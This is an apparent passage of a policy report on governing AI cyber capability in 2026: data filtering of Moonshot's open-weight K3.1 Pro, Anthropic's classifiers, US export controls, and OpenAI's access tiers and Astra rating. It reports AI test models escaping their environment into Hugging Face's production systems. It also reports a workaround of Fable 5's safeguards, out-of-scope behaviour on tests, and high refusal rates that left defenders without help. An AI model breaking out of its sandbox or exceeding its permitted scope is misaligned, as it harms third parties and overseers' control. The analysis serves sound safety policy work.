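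The scores do allow a rough check on the size of the damage. If programming had lost 0.80 in log-odds too, the version without the removals would have scored about 78% on Kimi Code Bench 3.0. The highest score Moonshot reports is 66.5%, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a command-line test, that version would have scored 81%, and the best reported score is 66.4%. Losses that large are hard to believe, so if the drop in cyber skill is real, it was probably larger than any drop on these two tests.

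This check is less useful for Program Bench, where K3.1 Pro scored only 31.5%. Its twin would have needed 51% for an equal loss, which is plausible, since Claude Opus 5.5 scored 65.0%. Moonshot's table also has no separate test of writing secure code, so a model that had become worse at adding the missing check to the hotel's routine might look undamaged.

Moonshot could settle most of this by publishing the twin's results on the coding tests. It has already trained the twin, and running the tests would take little compute compared with training.

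### Far better at exploits than K3

Moonshot's results on two public tests show how strong K3.1 Pro became despite the removals:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 42.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 34.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.0% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 74.7% | 20.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 15.0% |

(The table lists the closed models "with fallback", which means that a different model may answer when a safeguard objects. Their scores may therefore understate what they can do.)

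K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in July. The filtered K3.1 Pro scored 74.7% in the autumn, almost matching the July average of the leading US models. The rise is 1.83 in log-odds, more than twice the reduction that Moonshot measured on its own test. Moonshot and the two institutes ran ExploitBench separately, so differences in set-up could explain part of the 42-point rise, but probably not most of it.

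The improvement supports Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview, in which exploit skill grew out of general training. Moonshot added a great deal of reinforcement learning, tried to keep cyber tasks out of it, and still got a model that was much better at exploits. The strength of this evidence depends on how much cyber material Moonshot missed, which nobody outside the company knows.

The rise also weakens the distillation explanation. If K3 was poor at exploits because its training data lacked examples of them, more training of the kind Moonshot describes should have left that weakness largely in place, unless the removal of cyber data was very incomplete.

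K3.1 Pro also scored higher on ExploitGym (20.7%) than Xiaomi's larger model (17.8%), which was deliberately trained on security tasks. The two companies' models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of the data, but it does show that a developer can remove cyber data and still release a model that is better at exploits than a competitor's model trained on security tasks.

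### Which frontier the filter protects

Moonshot says it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". K3.1 Pro meets that aim, because it scores well below the best closed models on both public tests. But its unfiltered twin would probably have met it too. If the removals lowered the public scores by the same 0.80 in log-odds, the twin would have scored about 87% on ExploitBench and 37% on ExploitGym, both below GPT-6 Astra's scores.

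The absolute frontier is also a lenient standard for a model that anyone can download. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the cyber use of their strongest models, so attackers can't count on getting that level of help from them. A better comparison is with the strongest model whose weights are already public. By that standard, K3.1 Pro seems to have advanced the open-weight frontier, since it outscored K3, GLM-5.3 and Xiaomi's model on the public exploit tests for which each has a score. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash might be stronger than K3.1 Pro, since it solved slightly more of Moonshot's internal problems, but Moonshot's table gives no score for it on either public test.

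If Moonshot had chosen the open-weight frontier as its limit, a reduction of 0.80 would have been far too small. Lowering K3.1 Pro's ExploitBench score to K3's 32.2% would take a further reduction of 1.83.

### Why the removal matters more for open weights

Moonshot kept its promise to publish the weights by 4 November. Metro Libre reports that they became available that day, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) covered the release the next day.

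A company that runs its own model can respond to misuse after release by closing an account, tightening a safeguard classifier, or withdrawing the model. A developer can do none of this for copies of the weights that other people hold. AISI describes open models' growing cyber skill as "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". What the model did or didn't learn before release is therefore one of the few protections that remain in every copy, at least until somebody retrains it.

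The licence does little to stop people using the model for hacking. It lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute the model. According to Metro Libre, large hosting businesses must sign an agreement with Moonshot, and very successful products must display the model's name. Neither condition concerns hacking, and a criminal would ignore a ban on hacking anyway.

The model's size is more of an obstacle, especially for casual users. At full precision, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, and even heavy compression leaves 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home computer can handle. But well-funded groups can rent suitable machines, and Huawei has announced support for running the model on its own AI systems.

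Moonshot argues that open weights also help defenders, because more organisations can inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. When OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July, for example, the site used open-weight models in its defence, according to The Decoder. Removing cyber data makes such a model worse at defence as well as attack, unless the removal affects exploit development more than vulnerability discovery. A test that combines the two in a single score can't show whether it did.

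### Relearning

Fine-tuning restored much of the capability that filtering had removed in biology and medicine, sometimes for less than $100. With open weights, any user with the means can attempt this without the developer knowing.

A rough calculation suggests what this would involve for K3.1 Pro. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per token for each parameter in use, and the model uses about 104 billion of its parameters at a time. For 300 million tokens, the amount in the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, that gives

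6 × 104 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations

An AI chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second (an assumed figure) would need about 130 hours for the retraining. The weights would not fit on one chip, so the retrainer would need dozens at once and somebody who knows how to use them. The computation itself would cost little compared with what Moonshot spent on training.

Retraining on security text alone might not restore the model's cyber capability, because Moonshot removed practice tasks as well as data. A retrainer would also need new tasks and a way to score attempts at them, which takes more work than downloading documents. The raw material for such tasks is public, since Xiaomi started from OSS-Fuzz's public record of confirmed flaws.

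The filtered model may also have little to relearn. It already solves 81.0% of Moonshot's problems, and the removed material seems to help with only a few more. Someone who wants a capable open model for exploits might reasonably use K3.1 Pro as it is.

No outside group appears to have published a cyber evaluation of K3.1 Pro or a study of how quickly it relearns. Researchers can download the filtered model and measure how fast its score on ExploitBench or ExploitGym rises with further training. But without the unfiltered version, they can't tell when the model has recovered what the filter removed and started to learn something new. Moonshot could let an institute such as AISI test both versions privately, without releasing the more dangerous one.

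### China's draft export controls

About a week before Moonshot's announcement, China proposed export controls on some uses of AI in cyber security. The Indian Express reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate or alter malware, and restrict exports of AI-assisted tools for finding vulnerabilities. It cites the risk of attacks on critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems.

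Banning tools that produce malware and only restricting those that find flaws makes sense, because defenders have far more legitimate uses for the second kind. K3.1 Pro is harder to classify because it is a general model that people mostly use for programming and office work, but it can also find and exploit flaws. A rule limited to specialised security products would not cover it, and extending the rule to any model able to find flaws would include nearly every good programming assistant. Publishing weights on an international website also makes them available abroad, so whether a release counts as an export could matter more to Moonshot than how the draft defines a tool.

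Moonshot must have started training K3.1 Pro before the draft came out, so the draft can't have prompted it to remove the data, though the company may have expected rules of this kind. The measures were still open for public comment on 24 October.

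## April to December 2026: restricting use when the capability stays in the model

Moonshot had to weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro before release because it would have no control over the published weights. Anthropic and OpenAI run their strongest models on computers they control, so they can leave the cyber skill in the model and decide who uses it, and for what. Restricting use this way avoids having to separate security knowledge from programming knowledge during training, but a similar problem comes up with every request. A question about the missing length check in the hotel's routine reads the same whether it comes from the hotel's programmer or from somebody who wants to break in.

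### Project Glasswing

The simplest way to restrict use is to limit access to a short list of customers. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, it considered no existing safeguard good enough for a public release and let only a handful of organisations use the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. They included the partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for using the model in defensive security work.

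Only those on the access list could send requests to Mythos Preview, so Anthropic did not have to rely on a classifier to keep the public from using its cyber skill. But the list withheld the whole model, so people who wanted it only for building web shops had to wait too. Mythos Preview was also much better than its predecessors at ordinary programming, and Anthropic said its cyber skill came from the same general improvements.

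### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June, Anthropic released one underlying model as two products. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5, which had some of the safeguards lifted, went to the small group of defenders and infrastructure providers that already had Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it would deploy Mythos 5 in collaboration with the US government.

The products differ mostly in their safeguard classifiers, which check both user requests and model outputs. If a request to Fable 5 seems to involve certain kinds of cyber security, biology or chemistry, or an attempt at distillation, the system automatically passes it to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, which answers instead.

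Rerouting a flagged request to Opus 4.8 is gentler than refusing it, because Opus 4.8 will often answer a harmless question well enough if the classifier flags it by mistake. With safeguards off, Opus 4.8 wrote full exploits in 8.8% of Anthropic's Firefox trials, compared with 88.4% for Mythos 5, so Axios overstates the case when it reports that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Rerouting would cut the success rate on such a task to about a tenth of Mythos 5's, and any safeguards on Opus 4.8 would cut it further.

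### What false alarms cost

Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at launch. Some legitimate security and scientific work would also go to Opus 4.8, though Anthropic expected this to happen less often as testing continued. The company was working on a standard way for vetted users to get Mythos 5, but Penn gave no clear timeline.

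Even a low rate of false alarms can be a nuisance, because a coding agent may call the model hundreds of times during one task. If the classifier flags 0.5% of harmless calls (an invented rate) and the alarms are independent, a task of 200 calls has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm. In practice, false alarms would cluster. Somebody changing the colours of a web page might never see one, while somebody repairing a login system might see several in an hour. The average share of blocked calls therefore understates the disruption to people who write security-sensitive code, who are the programmers who most need a model that understands security.

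An intrusion also takes many calls, so a classifier that misses some of them has other chances to detect the intrusion. A developer has to choose how sensitive to make the classifier, and a setting that catches more attacks will usually interrupt ordinary work more often.

### The June export controls

Within days of Fable 5's release, the US government added its own restriction. According to Dasgupta's *Weighing The Implications Of The Anthropic Export Directive* (2026), the Commerce Department notified Anthropic on 12 June that both new models would be subject to the Export Administration Regulations. These rules govern the export of goods, software and technical information with both civilian and military uses.

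The directive told Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Hoefer 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

The government acted after researchers at Amazon reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model to look for software flaws and produce exploits. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports Anthropic's reply that most of its models could find the same flaw and produce the same demonstration. Hoefer adds that at least one security researcher who saw the work considered it defensive. Another report, based on a single source, tied the controls to fears that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but Anthropic said officials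 had never raised the matter. The directive is not public, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

If Anthropic's reply is correct, the controls blocked little that attackers could not get from the company's older models, which stayed on sale. A government that wants to restrict access to a model should therefore ask what the model adds to the help already available.

Nationality was also a poor test of who could be trusted. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it would have cut off a foreign engineer defending an American hospital but not an American criminal.

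Export controls also fitted the situation badly, because they usually concern a transfer across a border. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights of such models stay in the United States while people all over the world use them through cloud services. Hoefer asks whether the export is the weights, the act of answering a request, or the capability itself. He expects individual enforcement decisions to build up into something like a rule before anyone has publicly debated one.

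On 26 June, news emerged that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had allowed a list of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). In return, Anthropic agreed to look proactively for security risks in the models. It also offered the government more early access to models that could affect national security, and said it would share information about misuse.

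Anthropic also added new classifiers, which now block the reported workaround in most cases by moving the user to a weaker model. It admitted that they might flag more harmless requests and said it hoped to reduce these errors. After eighteen days, the government had largely returned to Anthropic's existing restrictions, which were a list of trusted organisations for one product and classifiers for the other, but the classifiers were now set more strictly.

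### Source code and compiled programs

Anthropic allows Claude Opus 5, released in July, to look for flaws when the user supplies source code, the text that programmers write, but not when the user supplies a compiled program, the translated version that computers run. Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 at finding memory errors, so the permission to search source code is very useful to defenders.

The rule probably relies on companies usually having the source code of their own software, while outsiders who buy the product get only the compiled version. The hotel's programmer could paste in the routine and ask what is wrong with it, but a thief who had copied the installed booking program from the front desk could not get the same help.

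This reasoning doesn't work for open-source software such as Firefox or Linux, where everybody has the source code. Those projects have to rely on finding and fixing their flaws before attackers do, and on limits on exploit development. The rule also hinders some defenders, because malicious software nearly always arrives compiled, and a factory may depend on old equipment whose manufacturer never shared the source code.

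### OpenAI's access tiers

OpenAI had begun restricting access by user in February with its Trusted Access for Cyber system, according to Developments Today's *A calmer tone in an anxious week for AI security*. The article reports that OpenAI wanted access to be as broad as possible without opening powerful cyber capabilities to everyone. In August the company reorganised Daybreak, its access programme for defenders, into two tiers, which it describes in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

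Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, for work such as finding flaws, reviewing code, analysing malicious software, responding to incidents and checking repairs. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained for security, beginning with GPT-5.6-Cyber, for authorised vulnerability research, exploit validation and security testing. According to Shivam in *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber model as AI cyber breaches surge*, users who join must verify their identity with OpenAI, use a secure account, make a legal declaration, and accept limits on what they may do and monitoring of their work.

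OpenAI tested the tiers with requests for advanced offensive work, such as building exploit chains, bypassing a login, or gaining more rights on a machine than an account should have.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95% |

These figures mostly measure whether the system complies with requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber is built on GPT-5.6 Sol, and extra training is very unlikely to have made it sixty times as capable.

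On these requests, an approved defender with Blue access does little better than an ordinary customer. OpenAI has in effect drawn the line between vulnerability discovery and exploit development, which are also the two skills that training seems to separate least badly. Defenders still sometimes need exploits to decide which flaws to repair first, for example when a team has 300 reported flaws and two engineers.

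### Defenders who could not get help

When OpenAI introduced the tiers, many defenders faced high refusal rates from all the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Complaints continued after the tiers were in place. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* relays a TechCrunch report that some security researchers consider Blue's limits a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

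The clearest case is from July, when OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model with reduced refusals. The models escaped the testing environment and reached Hugging Face's production systems while looking for solutions to ExploitGym. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber* cites a commentator who says Hugging Face's responders could not use frontier models during the incident. They turned to open-weight models instead.

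So the attacking models ran with reduced safeguards, while the defenders could get only models with full safeguards. A responder has to show a model the intruder's commands and malicious code and ask what they do, and a classifier may easily mistake this for part of an attack. Daybreak Blue, which lists incident response among its permitted uses, opened four weeks later. It helps only those who joined before an emergency, since few victims will have time to verify their identity and sign a legal declaration during one.

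The incident also shows a limit of gating that arises in the developer's own testing. Testers have to reduce refusals to measure what a model can do, so their tests expose the model's full skill. OpenAI later wrote that, based on its retrospective tests, the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack. That is reassuring about the products, but those safeguards were not protecting Hugging Face from the test.

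### Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets levels of dangerous capability and the precautions each one requires. In August, the company announced that it could not rule out the highest cyber level, Critical, for its next general model, GPT-6 Astra. It said it based this on internal evaluations from the preceding few days and on expert judgement.

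OpenAI confirmed the rating in September. It says that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and develop new exploits for them without step-by-step human guidance.

Irregular tested Astra on FrontierCyber, which gives a model an objective to achieve against real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found and exploited previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and in a browser's JavaScript engine, though the browser test left out an important outer defence. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that Astra's skill did not extend to fully hardened targets. The two models scored about the same on evasion, with 52% for Astra and 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

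OpenAI still released the model widely. Organisations in Daybreak got it first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Only a small group of trusted testers got the strongest cyber capabilities. The public version reviews code for security flaws and fixes them but refuses advanced requests such as writing a proof-of-concept exploit, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

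Part of this gate is inside the model, because OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful cyber requests more reliably. OpenAI combined this with monitoring outside the model that can stop unauthorised activity, so one layer may stop a request that gets past the other. OpenAI also monitors Astra's written reasoning within the company, but Campus Technology notes that this reasoning is harder to monitor under some adversarial conditions.

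### GPT-6 Cyber

In November, OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained further to find flaws, test how attackers could exploit them, and develop fixes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that only selected Daybreak Red customers could use the model at first, and that the rest of the tier would get access later. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber Critical, the same rating it gives Astra.

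Mozilla classified the 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws as high severity, and many now have fixes. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and developed working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol using the same testing system. The Linux work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per exploit.

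OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within the limits a customer sets. It tested this with a version of ExploitGym that offers the model a tempting service outside the permitted scope. Without any instructions about safe use, GPT-6 Cyber went out of scope in 0.07% of tests, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With instructions, it never did. This is encouraging for customers who let the model work unattended. However, its training included a simulation modelled on the Hugging Face incident, so it may do less well in situations less like that simulation.

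### If the specialised model is no better than Astra

OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cyber tasks, including those that Astra does not refuse. Results on the tasks Astra does not refuse matter because some comparisons measure only refusal. On RemoteExploitBench, GPT-6 Cyber completed 95% of the tasks, but Astra, with Daybreak Blue access, refused every one, so the result does not measure Astra's ability to complete them.

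Other scores roughly show how much the special training adds. The first three rows of this table compare a specialised model with the general model of the same generation, and the last two compare successive generations. Gains are in log-odds.

| Models | Test | Scores | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber | CyberGym | 81.8% → 85.6% | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 42.4% → 48.5% | 0.25 |
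| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber | Web security testing | 32% → 40.3% | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym | 32.1% → 48.5% | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber | 15.0% → 38.1% | 1.24 |

A new model generation seems to add more cyber skill than special training does. The comparison is rough because the tests differ. Astra's ExploitGym score also comes from Moonshot's table, where another model may have answered some requests. If refusals or substitutions lowered Astra's scores, the special training added even less.

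If an outside tester found that GPT-6 Cyber and Astra were equally capable with refusals removed, that would suggest the extra training mainly made GPT-6 Cyber willing to do the work and more careful about its limits. Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public, would then already have the dangerous skill. Vetting GPT-6 Cyber's customers would still make sense, but Astra's classifiers and refusals would matter more because far more people can send requests to Astra.

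A tie could also occur because the test is too easy. Astra already scores 100% on two of the three groups in Irregular's set of short challenges, so no specialised model could beat it there. FrontierCyber would be more informative because it leaves room for improvement.

A tie would also not prove that cyber skill comes from general training, because OpenAI may have given Astra much of the same security practice, as it did with GPT-5.3-Codex. Two models could be equal because neither needed security tasks or because both had plenty of them. Telling these explanations apart would require testing a version of Astra trained without those tasks. The distinction hardly matters for deciding who should have access, because a customer gets the skill whatever its source.

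### What should trigger a restriction

A government could require special precautions for any model whose developer trained it on cyber tasks. The rule would be easy to apply early, since a developer knows its training plan before it has a model. But Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Mythos Preview or Opus 5 on cyber tasks, so the rule would not cover either. It would cover small specialised models that answer security questions well but can do little practical work.

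OpenAI's ratings show the same problem. It gave a rating of High to GPT-5.6-Cyber, which it had trained specially for security, and a few weeks later gave the higher rating of Critical to Astra, a general model. A rule that applied only to specialised security models would have restricted the less capable of the two.

The effect of a rule about deliberate training would also depend heavily on its wording. A developer could truthfully say that the security repairs in ordinary pull requests were incidental, and regulators would have to inspect millions of tasks to find out how many contained such repairs.

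A threshold therefore has to depend mainly on measured capability, which testing can detect only once the model has it. OpenAI concluded that Astra might be Critical only after the model could do the work, and then had to isolate it more strictly and encrypt copies of its weights. Testing at intervals during training would give more warning. A developer's plan to add many cyber tasks could still be a reason to test earlier and more often, as long as developers without such a plan also have to test.

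### Testing every stronger general model

If general training can raise cyber skill, a developer cannot rely on its intentions or the size of an update to judge whether a new model is safe to release without restrictions. Anthropic's Firefox scores barely changed with Opus 4.7 and then rose steeply with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, so the first change would have been a poor guide to the next two.

Every substantially stronger general model needs a cyber test before release, including models sold for office work. Developers could keep the cost down by starting with a short, fixed set of tests and running the full set only if the scores have risen. They would need to test the model once without safeguards, to learn what it can do, and once with them, to learn what customers can get it to do.

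Keeping a supply of good tests is hard. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, the fastest in 5 hours and 18 minutes. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Success rates rose from zero to 100% of completed attempts in one generation, so the test could not rank the two newer models by success rate.

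Mathur also reports that a set-up error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no login credentials. The network had no human defenders. These are good reasons not to conclude that either model could break into any company. AISI still calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*) because both models did original security research of a kind AISI had not seen before.

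Building such a test is the expensive part. A typical successful run cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so a dozen runs cost a few thousand dollars at most. A small developer could afford to run a shared test but not to build one, which is a good reason for public institutes to provide shared tests.

Results also need to be timely, and AISI published its findings on 1 December, about two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra's public release and three months after GPT-6 Astra's. OpenAI replied that the public version has stricter limits and that its cyber functions require separate verification, according to UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, which cites The Guardian. The reply is fair, but it makes the case for release depend entirely on those restrictions.

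### A filtered public model beside a full one

Anthropic and OpenAI use safeguards to restrict the cyber capability of their public models instead of filtering it out. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and the public version of Astra retains the capability that led to the Critical rating. Anyone who gets past the safeguards can use the full capability. In June, a government cut off everyone's access to a general model because of that possibility.

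A developer could instead train a public model without the most dangerous security content and keep a full version for vetted users. Selective gradient masking could in principle produce both versions in one training run, though nobody has shown that it works for security. If the classifiers failed, the public model would expose less cyber capability than the full one. The developer might also be able to make the classifiers less strict, which would mean fewer false alarms for ordinary programmers.

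The benefit of filtering depends on how much it reduces capability, and so far the reduction looks small. Moonshot's removals lowered the success rate on its internal test from 90.5% to 81.0%. OpenAI's gates cut the share of offensive requests completed from 95% to 1.5%. The first result measures skill and the second mostly measures willingness, but together they suggest that safeguards provide nearly all the protection while they hold, and that the filter adds little. The filter matters when the safeguards fail, but it offers little protection if the model can still solve 81% of the problems.

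A filter aimed only at exploit development would probably be better. Programmers rarely need that skill, so the public model could still be good at finding and fixing flaws, and defenders who need exploits could apply for the full version. The two versions would differ much as Daybreak Blue and Red do now, except that the public model would be less able to write exploits, in addition to refusing more often.

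This arrangement needs a vetting system that reaches the people who need access. OpenAI says that thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, and it has announced a $1 billion programme for those who protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. Volunteers maintain much important software, and they may live in countries where an American company can't easily verify them. A good system would also admit organisations quickly during an incident, perhaps with temporary access under close monitoring, since Hugging Face could not have waited weeks for approval. Criminals will try to steal approved accounts, so the full version would need its own safeguards.

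For open weights, the full version would have to stay on the developer's computers, and only the filtered one could be public.

Gating also loses much of its value once an open-weight model has similar skill. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the open-weight GLM-5.2 performed about as well on AISI's narrow cyber tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. If open models trailed Astra by the same four months, they would reach its level around January 2027, though they may take longer to match it on long operations. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain’s toughest cyber test* reports an AISI warning that open-weight models with skills comparable to those shown on Zero Energy may appear in 2027. Until then, gating gives a head start only to defenders who are granted access.
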